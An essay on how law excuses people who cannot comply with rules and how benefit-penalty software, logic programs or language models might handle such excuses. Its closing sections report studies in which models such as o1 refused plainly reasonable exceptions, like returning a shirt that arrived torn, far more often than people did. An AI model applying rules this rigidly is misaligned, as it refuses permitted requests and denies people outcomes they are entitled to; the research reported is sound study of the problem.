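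*Turner v. Rogers* (2011) shows how easily a court can punish someone without checking whether he could obey. Michael Turner, who owed more than $5,000 in child support, told a South Carolina judge that he had been using drugs and had later broken his back. The judge sentenced him to 12 months without asking about his finances, and left blank the space on the order for recording whether he could pay. The Supreme Court ruled that the state had violated Turner's rights. It did not require a free lawyer in every such case, but said that when a parent has none, the trial court should at least tell him that ability to pay is the critical issue, use a form to collect the financial facts, let him respond, and make an express finding on whether he can pay.

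Many American courts refuse to excuse people who deliberately make themselves unable to comply. Stephan Lawrence, a bankrupt trader, had moved about $7 million into an offshore trust and said he could not get it back. Judges kept him in jail for more than six years. His case shows the difficulty with this approach. The longer someone stays in jail when turning over the money would free him, the more likely it is that he cannot reach it.

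### "Reasonable excuse" for a late tax return

On 2 January 2012, four weeks before the deadline, Christine Perrin tried to file her British tax return online. The website gave her a submission receipt with a reference number, but she had not completed a final step, so the tax authority, HMRC, never received the return. From May, HMRC charged her £10 a day, up to the maximum of £900.

Parliament permits these daily penalties only if HMRC "decide" that they should be payable. In *Donaldson v HMRC* (2016) the Court of Appeal held that a single policy decision covering everyone more than three months late was enough, so nobody at HMRC had to consider Perrin's circumstances before sending the notice. Her protection was that she could raise an excuse afterwards.

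She argued that she honestly believed she had filed. The Upper Tribunal's *Christine Perrin v HMRC* (2018) held that an honest belief is not enough, because it must also be reasonable. A man who hears in the pub that Parliament has abolished tax returns may sincerely believe it, but he still has no reasonable excuse. HMRC must first prove the breach with evidence, and a mere assertion will not do. The taxpayer must then prove the facts behind the excuse, on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that they are more likely than not. The judges suggested four steps for deciding whether the excuse succeeds:

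1. Establish which facts the taxpayer is relying on.
2. Decide which of them are proven.
3. Decide whether the proven facts amount to an objectively reasonable excuse for this taxpayer in those circumstances, and when the excuse ended.
4. Decide whether the taxpayer put things right without unreasonable delay after it ended.

Perrin's excuse was good at first, since a reasonable person would think that a submission receipt means the return has been submitted. The excuse ended in May 2012, when HMRC wrote to tell her there was another step. She tried again in June but used the form for the wrong year. HMRC pointed this out in July under the heading "interest" at the end of a long letter, but she did not read that part. She filed correctly on 20 September. A lower tribunal thought that a reasonable taxpayer would have read the whole letter and that two months was too long, and the Upper Tribunal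 found no legal error in its decision. The Upper Tribunal was concerned, however, that people with little experience of technology might make her original mistake. HMRC has since stopped calling the number on an unsent return a submission receipt.

This test falls between asking what Perrin herself could do and asking what an average person could do. It compares the taxpayer with someone who takes their tax duties seriously but has the same experience, health and misfortunes. In the 1991 *Clean Car* case, on which the judges relied, a company claimed back a tax payment three months early while its managing director's daughter was in hospital with a very serious disease. The tribunal excused the mistake, taking into account both her illness and his unfamiliarity with some complicated rules.

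The excuse also covers much more than impossibility. The Upper Tribunal criticised HMRC for continuing to argue that only an "unforeseeable or inescapable" event qualifies, and it accepted that people can reasonably be ignorant of an obscure rule. Parliament set a stricter test for a shortage of funds, which counts only if events outside the taxpayer's control caused it. Later in 2018 the tribunal had "considerable sympathy" for Timothy Raggatt, a senior barrister who had not paid his tax, but rejected his appeal, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2018).

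Proof can be a problem even for people with a good excuse. In one appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, a company facing penalties for late returns said it could not get Mr Phillimore's medical records because his partner had prevented it. HMRC disputed the excuse, and its representative pointed to the second of the four steps, whether the facts were proven. Under *CH160900*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, the onus is on the taxpayer, but staff should ask only for evidence that is reasonable and proportionate, and should consider extra support for people who have trouble communicating.

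### Broken contracts

In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a promoter sued the owners of a music hall for breaking their contract to provide it for a series of concerts. The hall had burned down six days before the concerts were due to begin. The English court excused the owners because both sides had assumed that the hall would still exist, and nobody was to blame for the fire.

American courts also excuse people from a contractual duty that has become impracticable, meaning extremely difficult or expensive because of an event both sides had assumed would not happen. Courts apply this excuse narrowly. In *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966), the closure of the Suez Canal forced a ship carrying wheat to Iran to sail around Africa. The detour added about $44,000 to the cost of a voyage priced at about $306,000. The court refused the shipowner any extra payment, partly because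 the company could have foreseen the closure and insured against it.

Courts usually ask whether anybody could have performed the contract, so a builder who runs out of money is still liable. They make an exception when the contract requires a particular person, which excuses a concert pianist who falls ill. The woman who missed her appointment because she was on a hospital ward resembles the pianist, because nobody else could have attended for her.

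A party that asks to be excused must prove that an event made performance impossible, but does not always have to prove that the event was not its fault. In *Joseph Constantine Steamship Line v Imperial Smelting* (1942), an unexplained explosion disabled a ship before it could load its cargo. Britain's highest court excused the ship's owners because the other side could not prove that the owners had caused the explosion. The owners would have lost if they had needed to prove their innocence.

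### What a programmer would have to decide

These doctrines differ on all three of the practical matters that software has to settle.

| Doctrine | Who has to prove what | If people caused their own inability | Whose ability counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility as a criminal defence (*Jetha*) | The accused points to some evidence; the prosecution proves guilt | Usually no excuse, but Jetha did not know the date when he left | Anyone in the accused's position |
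| Strict liability (*Larsonneur*) | The prosecution proves only the breach | Irrelevant | Nobody's |
| Status and conduct (*Grants Pass*) | The prosecution proves an act | Irrelevant to whether the law punishes a status | Nobody's, unless another defence applies |
| Unpaid fines (*Bearden*) | The court must find fault, or no adequate alternative, before imprisoning; the person is expected to show efforts to pay | No protection for someone who squandered the money | This person's, with reasonable efforts |
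| Civil contempt (*Turner*) | The person produces evidence of present inability | Many courts refuse the excuse | This person's, at the time of the hearing |
| Tax penalties (*Perrin*) | HMRC proves the breach; the taxpayer proves the excuse | Lack of money counts only if outside events caused it | A responsible taxpayer with this person's attributes |
| Contract (*Taylor*) | The party that failed to perform proves the event; in England the other side proves fault | No excuse | Anyone's, except where one particular person must perform |

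To apply the test in *Perrin*, a system would have to store the breach and the excuse separately, with the evidence for each. It would also have to record when the excuse ended and allow a reasonable period after that. This could matter a great deal to the woman in hospital, whose five business days to respond all pass while she is on the ward. A British tax tribunal would start counting only when she was well enough to deal with the matter, which might be some time after she went home. The change would take a single extra date field, though someone would still have to find out the date.

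The programmer must also decide how far back the system should look for fault, and what the person must have known at that point. A system that looks only at the time of the appointment would excuse the job seeker in Spain, while one that looks back without limit would blame Jetha and perhaps anyone who ever ignored a doctor's advice. A workable rule might count only choices people made after they learned of the duty, when they could see they were risking a failure to comply.

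The space on Michael Turner's form for recording whether he could pay was left blank. Software also has to handle cases where nobody has recorded whether a person could comply, and a programmer who does not think about them will probably let the penalty proceed. *Turner* and *Bearden* suggest that the penalty should wait, at least where it is jail, since both require a finding on ability to pay first. *Bearden* would also require the system to have an alternative to offer, such as more time, before it imposed the harshest penalty.

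The third step in *Perrin* is much harder to write down in advance. The judges called it a value judgment and accepted that two tribunals might reasonably reach different answers on the same facts. A programmer can list illness and bereavement as excuses, but no list would include the case of a managing director who misunderstood the tax rules on building work while his daughter was seriously ill.

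### Why the law sometimes penalises people without fault

Despite these excuses, courts and legislators accept many penalties that do not depend on fault. In Hart's example, a dairy that sells adulterated milk may have to pay a fine however careful it was. He described strict liability as a compromise with other values, and complained that it was not always clear which value had taken priority. Kenneth Simons, in a 1997 article, writes that it seems at first sight a straightforward case of punishing the blameless, which may have useful consequences but is unfair if punishment should be deserved. He then asks whether that condemnation is always justified. Larkin (2016), in *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, thinks some of these offences are defensible.

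Fuller accepted strict liability for blasting with explosives because the blaster, like a factory owner who chooses a risky business, can treat damages as a cost of doing business. The public may also need protection from dangers such as bad milk and drunk drivers, whether or not anyone is at fault. Penalties for strict liability offences are often small, although Larsonneur was imprisoned.

Gardner gives a milder defence in *Strict Liability in Private Law*, arguing that people can be bound to offer a justification or excuse even for actions that were morally blameless. This would support asking the woman on the ward where she had been, but not stopping her money before she could answer.

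A benefit claimant who misses an appointment endangers nobody and is not running a business. Hart's reason for the law's short list of excuses was that some excuses are very hard to check, and that reason applies best to claimants.

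## The case for fixed rules, with or without listed exemptions

Two of the four views share the premise that software should not judge individuals. People who hold the first would apply the attendance rule as written to the woman in hospital, and leave her case to legislators, an appeal or a hardship fund. People who hold the second would add an exemption for hospital patients, so that the system only has to check whether someone is a patient and doesn't have to assess their explanation.

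### Why a rule cannot yield whenever it fits badly

A minimum driving age of sixteen stops some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving and allows some reckless sixteen-year-olds to drive. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer uses this example in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) to explain that a rule is a generalisation people follow even where it serves its purpose badly. An official who lets each careful fifteen-year-old drive is applying the purpose directly and treating the age limit as a rule of thumb. Schauer concludes that if an institution may set a rule aside whenever doing so would serve the rule's purpose, it is not a rule for that institution.

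In *The Gap* (1991), Larry Alexander considered a rule with an escape clause, which told people to obey unless they had stronger reasons to disobey, even after counting the harm to the rule. He thought such a rule would be almost useless. If a benefit agency told claimants to attend on Tuesday unless, all things considered, they had a better reason to be elsewhere, they would be left to decide for themselves, much as if there were no rule.

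*The deceptive nature of rules*, which Alexander wrote with the legal scholar Emily Sherwin, gives the example of a rule that drivers must stop at intersections. Drivers who treat the rule as advice will stop only when they think it necessary. Some will be right to drive on, but more may be wrong, because drivers may know little about the traffic and give too much weight to their own hurry. The roads may then be more dangerous than if everyone always stopped. The lawmaker therefore wants a "serious rule", one that people follow in every case it covers, while knowing that following it will sometimes be wrong.

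So a good rule can leave out a good exception, because people would claim it wrongly more often than rightly. Some people will break the law for sound moral reasons. In *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, a memoir of his work with Schauer, Alexander (2026) still accepts that these "morally innocent" people will be legally guilty and that the law will punish them.

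### Which method makes fewer mistakes

Schauer asks whether it is really immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten. Sherwin (1999), in *Legal Rules and Social Reform*, states more generally that an authority has reason to issue serious rules if they prevent more error than they cause.

Invented numbers for missed appointments show how the test might work. Suppose 1,000 people miss an appointment and 50 of them could not attend. A fixed rule penalises all 1,000, which produces 50 false penalties and no other errors. Now suppose a reviewer hears everybody's excuse, recognises 40 of the 50 genuine ones, and also believes 95 of the other 950 people. The reviewer makes 10 false penalties and accepts 95 false excuses, a total of 105 errors, so the fixed rule does much better if every error counts equally.

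A simple count treats the two errors as equally bad, but losing the money you live on is surely worse than the state's paying somebody who could have attended. If a false penalty is *w* times as bad as a false excuse, the fixed rule's errors have a total weight of 50*w* and the reviewer's 10*w* + 95, so the reviewer does better once *w* is more than about 2.4. Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests a *w* of about ten. The answer also depends on how many people could not comply. If 200 of the 1,000 could not attend, and the reviewer is as accurate as before, the fixed rule makes 200 errors and the reviewer 120, so the reviewer does better even if both errors are equally bad.

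A defender of fixed rules can reply that the reviewer will become less accurate over time. Once people learn that saying they were in hospital gets them excused, more of them will say it, and some who would have attended will stay at home. Under a fixed rule, nobody gains by inventing an excuse. This objection is serious, and its strength depends on how quickly such stories spread and how hard they are to check.

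Schauer thinks the officials who should have the power to depart from a rule vary by institution, country and period, depending on who is likely to make the worse mistakes. He does not claim that rules are always better on balance.

### Equal treatment and the authority to waive

A fixed rule gives two people with the same record the same result, which human officials often fail to do. If officials share the instincts of Buckwalter and Turri's participants, they will excuse a claimant who has had a car accident more readily than one with depression. In *The Law of AI for Good*, Orly Lobel complains that regulators hold machines to a standard they do not apply to people. She argues that digital technology is already gaining an advantage over people in making consistent, non-discriminatory decisions, and proposes a right, under certain conditions, to have a machine decide. She is defending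 AI in general, including systems that can learn human prejudices from data. The argument from consistency is safer for fixed-rule software, though such software can also be consistently wrong and penalise both claimants unfairly.

Another common argument for fixed rules is that they are predictable. Claimants who know exactly what will cost them money can plan around it without a lawyer or a sympathetic official. Schauer thinks people often overstate this benefit, and it helps little when someone could not have acted on the knowledge.

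Schauer puts more weight on who may change a rule. American police need a court order for electronic surveillance, except in certain emergencies. Suppose an officer correctly judges that listening in without an order, in a case the exceptions do not cover, would stop a dangerous criminal and do no harm. Schauer would still hesitate to let the officer decide, because the officer's job is to apply the rule and somebody else's is to revise it. His book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) likewise defends rules as a way of dividing power among decision makers. He discusses *United States v. Locke*, in which a statute required people to file documents "before December 31". The drafters had obviously made a mistake, but the Supreme Court held plaintiffs who had filed on 31 December to the literal deadline.

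If police officers and judges should hesitate to waive what a legislature has enacted, software that administers benefits should surely not do it at all. Nobody elected or appointed the software, and the contractor who wrote it has no power to excuse violations. On this view, software that excuses them makes law without authority, even when the results are kind.

The same argument counts against programs that ignore excuses written into the law. Many statutes contain one. Parliament gave British taxpayers a defence of reasonable excuse, and Australian job seekers have one too. A programmer who leaves out such an excuse changes the rule, with no more authority than one who adds an exemption. So the argument for applying the rule as written supports a penalty without excuses only where the legislature chose one, as the British department says Parliament did for the disabled man who could not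 report that he was in hospital.

### People the rule cannot guide

Schauer and Alexander are mostly concerned with people who break a rule because they think they know better. They see a case for punishing even those who were right, because doing so deters the larger number who would be wrong. The woman on the ward did not think she knew better. She had no decision to make, and no threat could have changed what she did. Fuller's objection to laws that demand the impossible applies here, because a rule cannot guide a class of people who are unable to obey it.

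A lawmaker can foresee that some claimants will be in hospital on Tuesday, even without knowing which ones. A defender might still say that the rule guides everyone else, and that nobody could have known in advance that she would be an exception. If penalising patients does any good, it is by discouraging other people from telling false stories and by saving the cost of checking true ones. Whether that is worth her income depends on how expensive the check would be.

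An appeal helps her only if she can bring one, and whether people in her position get access to appeals is an empirical question. The staff of a hardship fund can pay her because she has no money, without deciding whether she is telling the truth. But she would normally have to apply, and she still has no phone.

In Schauer's own account, American judges follow a rule unless they see a very strong reason not to, so the rules are not absolute. The judges look for such a reason only with a quick "peek" at the rest of the case. A penalty system could do something similar by searching a claimant's records before it stops any payments. The Australian software already does a little of this when it looks for an existing exemption before accepting a report of non-compliance.

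Officials' reluctance to punish used to provide another safeguard. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, points out that a threat of punishment is credible only if officials are willing to punish people whose violations may have been justified or excusable, and officials are often unwilling. In 1991 Alexander mentioned one possible remedy, making punishment more automatic and less subject to "the human instinct to withhold punishment". Software can now do that. Schauer, though, thought that some departures from the rules by judges might be a necessary "pressure-release valve" for results too unjust or silly for a society to tolerate. A fully automated system does not allow such departures, so those results continue until the legislature changes the rule.

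### Exemptions as part of the rule

Supporters of the second view can accept nearly everything Schauer says. The surveillance rule already has a short list of exceptions for emergencies involving national security or organised crime. An officer who relies on one of these exceptions is applying the rule, and would be revising it only by inventing another. Similarly, a legislature that exempts hospital patients has made a different fixed rule.

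Alexander's reason for leaving out good exceptions also applies to some of them more than others. People would constantly misapply an exemption for anyone with a good reason to be absent. They would have much less chance to misapply an exemption for anyone a hospital has recorded as an inpatient, because neither the claimant nor an official has to judge anything. So where a reliable record exists, listing the exemption produces fewer errors than omitting it, which is the first view's own test. If the system looks up the record itself, the woman gets a data-matched exemption without having to do anything. American states have to do this matching for the exemptions from Medicaid's new work requirements.

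Programmers have known how to write such rules for forty years. In 1986, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues turned the 1981 Act that defines British citizenship into a program, described in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They chose the Act partly because, like much legislation, it consists largely of definitions. They wrote the program in Prolog, a language in which a program is a collection of facts and "if" statements. Each "if" statement gives a conclusion and conditions that are enough to establish it. Two statements with the same conclusion give two separate ways to establish it.

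A programmer can code an exemption by replacing "unless" with "and not". For example, a claimant loses money if she missed the appointment and was not excused. The excuse can have its own exception, written the same way, and the programmer can nest exceptions to any depth.

Sergot's team handled "not" with a convention called negation as failure, in which the program treats a condition as false unless it can show that the condition is true. If it cannot show that a person was excused, it treats "not excused" as true. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, the team thought this acceptable because legislation often lists every case in which a condition holds. For vague conditions such as "good character", the program could ask the user.

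### The hospital rule in code

Written in this style, a simple version of the attendance rule takes three lines:

```
penalty  if  missed  and not excused
excused  if  double_booked
excused  if  in_hospital  and not could_have_called
```

The second line covers double bookings. The "not" in the third line denies the excuse to anyone who could have called beforehand, as Services Australia does. The woman was in hospital and could not have called, so the third line excuses her missed appointment and the first line does not apply. A patient in hospital for a planned operation, with a phone by the bed all weekend, could have called and so would lose money.

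The program uses four yes-or-no facts, which makes sixteen possible cases, few enough for anyone to check by hand. It imposes a penalty in three of them. In all three, the person missed the appointment and the agency had not double-booked them. In two, the person was not in hospital, and it makes no difference whether they could have called. In the third, they were in hospital but could have called.

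All this assumes that the facts are in the system. The program treats anything it cannot show as false. If no one has told the agency about the ambulance, the program treats `in_hospital` as false and penalises her. If the system records that she was in hospital but has no information about her phone, the program cannot show that she could have called, so it excuses her. In effect, she has the burden of proof on the first point and the agency has it on the second. A programmer can shift that burden without noticing. The condition `and could_not_call` looks the same in English as `and not could_have_called`, but it would require her to prove both points.

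One more condition puts the burden back on the agency:

```
penalty  if  missed  and not excused  and hospital_records_searched
```

If nobody has run the search, the program treats the new condition as false and imposes no penalty, so missing information now protects her. Some errors remain, for example if she is in a private hospital that shares no data or a clerk has misspelt her name, but an agency can at least count and investigate those. The agency would also need a rule for searches that never finish. Otherwise, a broken link to the hospital would stop all penalties.

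### Nested exceptions and language models

If language models can read a statute and apply it directly, an agency may not need to write any of this code. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested how well models do this when exceptions have their own exceptions. All three work for Aethis, which develops the alternative they recommend.

The researchers wrote 225 scenarios. Of these, 99 concerned two real requirements for British citizenship, knowledge of English and of life in the UK. Another 68 came from an invented law on spacecraft crews and 58 from an invented insurance policy modelled on real London contracts. Each model received the full text of the rules and a list of facts about the applicant, and had to decide whether the person qualified. The researchers usually ran each scenario three times and took the majority answer. They did not test every model on every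 set.

The most capable models they tried on the citizenship questions answered all 99 correctly. The spacecraft law was harder. Crew members must have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age. If A stands for meeting the basic requirement, B for being 60 or over, C for an orbital mission and D for having 1,000 hours, a person qualifies when this formula is true:

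A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age. GPT-5.4 got it right every time.

Simpson and colleagues ran the tests in March 2026 and repeated many of them in April, after adding 16 scenarios to the insurance set. These are the numbers of correct answers:

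| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not repeated | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | not tested | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | not repeated | not tested | not tested |
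| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

In March, the models' errors in these tests were all rejections of people or claims that qualified. In a benefit system, those would be false penalties. When Claude Opus 4.6 was run ten more times on each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed, it was wrong all 70 times.

They also tried a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected four people instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20, including one with 499 flight hours, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent. This shows that an agency trying to wrongly penalise fewer people could end up wrongly excusing many more. It does not show that better instructions never work, because this was only one prompt and it caused a single error on GPT-5.4.

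By April the strongest models were getting almost every case right, so the researchers wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right with low reasoning and 19 at its default setting, which used no extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. Laboratories have since released stronger models, which would probably do better. The study is therefore weak evidence that today's best models cannot follow nested exceptions.

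Its better argument is that a model can change without notice. Claude Opus 4.6 went from seven errors to one between March and April, under the same name and with no announcement. An agency that had tested the model in March would not have known that it was using something different in April. This change was an improvement, but the next could be for the worse, and claimants with identical facts could get different answers a month apart.

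### Models that draft and an engine that decides

Simpson and colleagues' remedy is to use the language model earlier. It reads the legislation and drafts rules in a restricted programming language, citing the clause behind each one. Experts write test cases with expected answers, and the rules must pass these tests before they are used. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions hold, then applies the finished rules to each person. No language model takes part in that step, so the same facts always give the same answer.

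Simpson and colleagues' engine scored 225 out of 225, but the answers counted as correct were those that followed from the engine's own rules. The researchers acknowledge that they guarantee only that the engine applies its rules correctly, not that the rules match the law. A mistake in drafting the rules would produce the same wrong answer for everybody.

A fairer test used 949 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks. A language model extracted the facts from each question and the engine applied the rule. The combination got 94.8 per cent right, significantly more than any of three language models working alone. Most of the benefit came where a rule had several parts. For instance, on questions about whether evidence was hearsay, the combination got 45 of 47 right, while the models alone got between 35 and 40. But the researchers had picked that task because it suited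 their method. On six tasks they chose at random, the advantage over the two Claude models could have been chance. GPT-5.4 did much worse on those tasks, largely because of how the prompt presented examples. On one of them, its score rose from 54 to 93 per cent when the researchers removed the examples.

For the attendance rule, the test cases might include the woman on the ward, the claimant with two bookings, the patient with a phone and the job seeker who flew to Spain. Rules that penalised either of the first two would fail. The agency would rerun these tests after every change, to check that a new exemption for jurors, for example, had not accidentally removed the one for patients.

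A solver can also look for mistakes that nobody thought to test for. An auditor can use it to check whether any combination of facts leads to a penalty for someone who was in hospital and could not call. Checking by hand is practical with four facts, but twenty yes-or-no facts make more than a million combinations. The auditor must treat being in hospital and having a hospital record as separate facts. Otherwise the solver will find no case in which the three-line program penalises such a patient, even though it penalises the woman whose hospital stay was not recorded.

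### What no list foresees

Schauer accepts that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in a case nobody imagined, or could have imagined, when writing it. Discussing hopes that AI will perfect the law, Klaus Günther similarly argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (2026) that lawmakers work from past cases and can only partly predict how a rule will apply to new ones.

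Some legal scholars would replace the list with a rule for each person. Günther describes a proposal for "micro-directives", in which the legislature sets only a goal, such as safe roads, and software calculates each driver's speed limit from the weather, the time and the driver's experience. A benefit agency could similarly ask each claimant only for what her data suggested she could manage. This would suit someone with a long-term illness better than a standard appointment, but the agency would need to know a great deal about her. Even then, it could not have known on Monday morning about the ambulance.

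A list of exemptions also favours people whose troubles leave a record. Hospital admissions, deaths in the family and jury service produce documents, but having no bus fare or having undiagnosed depression does not. Requiring a record makes it difficult to invent excuses, so the list cannot easily cover people who lack one without losing much of its advantage.

The best reply is that lawmakers can improve the list. Suppose a claimant wins an appeal because floods cut off her village. The legislature, or an official with power to make regulations, can then exempt people in flooded areas so that the next person doesn't need to appeal. The first claimant still goes without money during her appeal. But if the agency has kept addresses and dates, it can apply the exemption to old cases and refund everyone else penalised because of the flood, including people who never complained, whereas a human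 official who becomes more lenient does nothing for people already penalised.

Written rules are also easier to inspect than an official's habits. Citron could identify the mistakes in Colorado's benefits system by comparing its rules with the law. But the fact that the rules could be inspected did not prevent pregnant women from losing Medicaid. An audit helps only if somebody carries it out and has the power to correct the mistakes it finds.

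Legislators often cover cases they cannot foresee by ending a list of exemptions with words such as "or any other good reason". A programmer can include that as a condition, as Sergot's team did with "good character", but the program cannot determine whether the condition is met, so it needs the answer as input.

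## The case for letting an AI model judge excuses

When a list of exemptions ends with "any other good reason", somebody has to decide what counts as one. People who hold the third view would give that job to a language model.

Supporters argue that excuses are too varied to list and too numerous for officials to hear. No list would cover the managing director's tax mistake, but anyone who read his letter could see why his daughter's illness mattered. A language model can also read such letters, at any hour and in the writer's own language, before a claimant's payment stops.

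*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, built at the bank Capital One, that checks messages against policies its operator has written. On a machine with four processors, the model took about 12 seconds per message when it wrote out its reasoning and under 3 seconds when it did not. At 12 seconds each, one such machine could process Australia's 1.37 million yearly payment suspensions in a little over six months, though excuses would take longer than short messages because the model would have to look things up. Officials spending 15 minutes on each suspension would need about 343,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 200 people. A rich country could hire that many, so the argument from scale is about cost and speed.

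### How such a system would work

After a missed appointment, for example, the system would first collect the person's account of what happened, when the obstacle began and ended, and whether they could have called. It would then split the account into separate claims, such as "in hospital from Monday night" and "phone at home", because each needs different evidence.

Next the system checks each claim against the records the agency may lawfully search, such as hospital admissions, train cancellations and the agency's own diary. The records may confirm a claim, contradict it or do neither, and the system must not treat a lack of confirmation as a contradiction. If hospital records show that a man was discharged on Sunday, his claim that he was on a ward on Tuesday is probably false. But the lack of a record showing that a woman couldn't afford the bus fare means very little, because no such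 records exist.

The model then compares the facts with the purpose of the rule. Australia's Department of Social Services says financial penalties are for people who fail repeatedly and deliberately, and a woman in an ambulance has not failed deliberately. A patient with a phone by the bed is harder to judge because she could not attend but could have called. The model has to determine whether the penalty is for failing to attend or failing to call.

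Finally, the model decides the case or refers it to an official. In a cautious version, it may accept an excuse on its own but must refer every case in which it would reject one. In a bolder version, it may also impose the penalty.

Both versions are a problem for the woman on the ward, because she has given the model no explanation to weigh. The system helps her only if it responds to silence by searching the records or making a referral, rather than assuming she has no excuse.

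### People and models on the same ten exceptions

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compared how people and models treat cases that fall outside a rule. The researchers wrote ten short scenarios with six versions of each, which usually differed in how far the case departed from the rule. In December 2024, 303 Americans recruited online answered one randomly chosen version of each scenario and explained their answers. The researchers put the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, between five and 1,000 times per version.

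The scenarios test several different things:

| Scenario | Rule | Why someone asks for an exception | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt return | Original condition only | The shirt arrived torn | Inability |
| University place | Test score of at least 1000 | Ill on the day, with a doctor's note, and too poor to resit | Inability |
| Business loan | Credit score of at least 580 | Hardship outside the applicant's control | Partly inability |
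| Red light | Wait for green | Someone has fainted up ahead | A conflicting duty |
| Late essay | Due at noon | The student took "12pm" to mean midnight | An honest mistake |
| Cheap air ticket | No changes | The customer's father is entering a hospice | Compassion |
| Executive's calls | None after 5pm | The executive's child can only talk at 6pm | Who is asking |
| Food stamps | Monthly income of $150 or less for same-day help | Income of $151 | Leniency near a threshold |
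| Pizza delivery | Within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | Leniency near a threshold |
| Flour for a friend | Pay no more than $10 | The cheapest costs $10.01 | Leniency near a threshold |

The shirt is the clearest case of inability, because the customer never had an undamaged shirt to return. The student could not do well on the day or afford another try, but a university may still want evidence that he can do the work. A bank also has a reason to refuse a blameless applicant who may not repay. Even in these scenarios, what changes from level to level is how badly the shirt was torn or how low the score was. None of the ten scenarios varies only whether the person could have complied.

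People readily made exceptions. Of those who read that the shirt arrived torn, 72.7 per cent would take it back, often because the damage was not the customer's fault. Most people (83.3 per cent) would run the red light to help someone who had fainted. They were about as lenient when a case was just over a limit, with 92.3 per cent willing to pay the extra cent for flour and 79.1 per cent willing to give food stamps to the family with a dollar too much. Most would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 90.6 per cent refused to go 15 miles outside it.

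The models nearly always refused, however small the departure from the rule. OpenAI's o1 would not take back the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, than Anthropic's in 58, than Meta's in 55 and than Google's in 48. The models were most flexible about the shirt and the red light. Both scenarios involve a genuine excuse, which the models may have given some weight, though they still refused most of the returns.

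A model can disagree with the public and still be right. A friend who sets a limit of $10 will surely forgive a cent, but a welfare counsellor has no authority to raise the income limit by a dollar, even though nearly eight in ten people would have done so. The torn shirt case is a more serious failure, since the shop presumably wanted to stop customers from returning shirts they had damaged themselves.

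None of the ten rules mentioned excuses, either. A model that treats the rule as complete will refuse the torn shirt, but might accept it if the rule ended with "unless the damage was not the customer's fault". Benefit rules usually contain such a clause. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what these models did with rules that had no exceptions, but weaker evidence of how they would apply "reasonable excuse".

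### Attempts to make models more flexible

The researchers first tried telling models to use an ethical framework. The models changed their reasons but mostly kept their answers. GPT-4o declined to pay the extra cent whether it was told to consider consequences (the friend might be upset), duty (the friend had given an instruction) or virtue (keeping to the limit showed trustworthiness).

Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason in steps only slightly reduced the average difference between its refusal rates and people's, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

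In *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) had more success with a longer prompt, instructing GPT-4o to separate the user's goal from the rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, compare the results of following and breaking it, and then decide. On 20 scenarios, the model gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time, up from 80 per cent with no special prompt. That is a difference of three scenarios, and Khan alone decided which answers were right. Even the 80 per cent contrasts with the finding of DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues that the same model was almost completely rigid, so how rigid a model appears must depend a good deal on who writes the scenarios.

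Khan counted only one answer as wrong, a refusal to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, and later thought the refusal was the safer choice. The case also shows a risk for an agency using this method, since the model itself decides which rules are soft.

The largest gains came from fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' answers, either as a bare yes or no or with the explanation attached. They also tested each model on scenarios it had not trained on. These are the average gaps between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

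| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes or no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned much more from 50 explanations per scenario than from 303 bare answers. Gemini did slightly better with the bare answers. The GPT-4o figures cover only four or five of the scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for the rest.

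A model could close the gap just by refusing less. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the levels, and found that the trained models matched people much better when the levels were in the right order. So the models had learned that a cent matters less than $15. They may not have learned to distinguish people who could not comply from those who could, because the ability to comply hardly varied across the levels.

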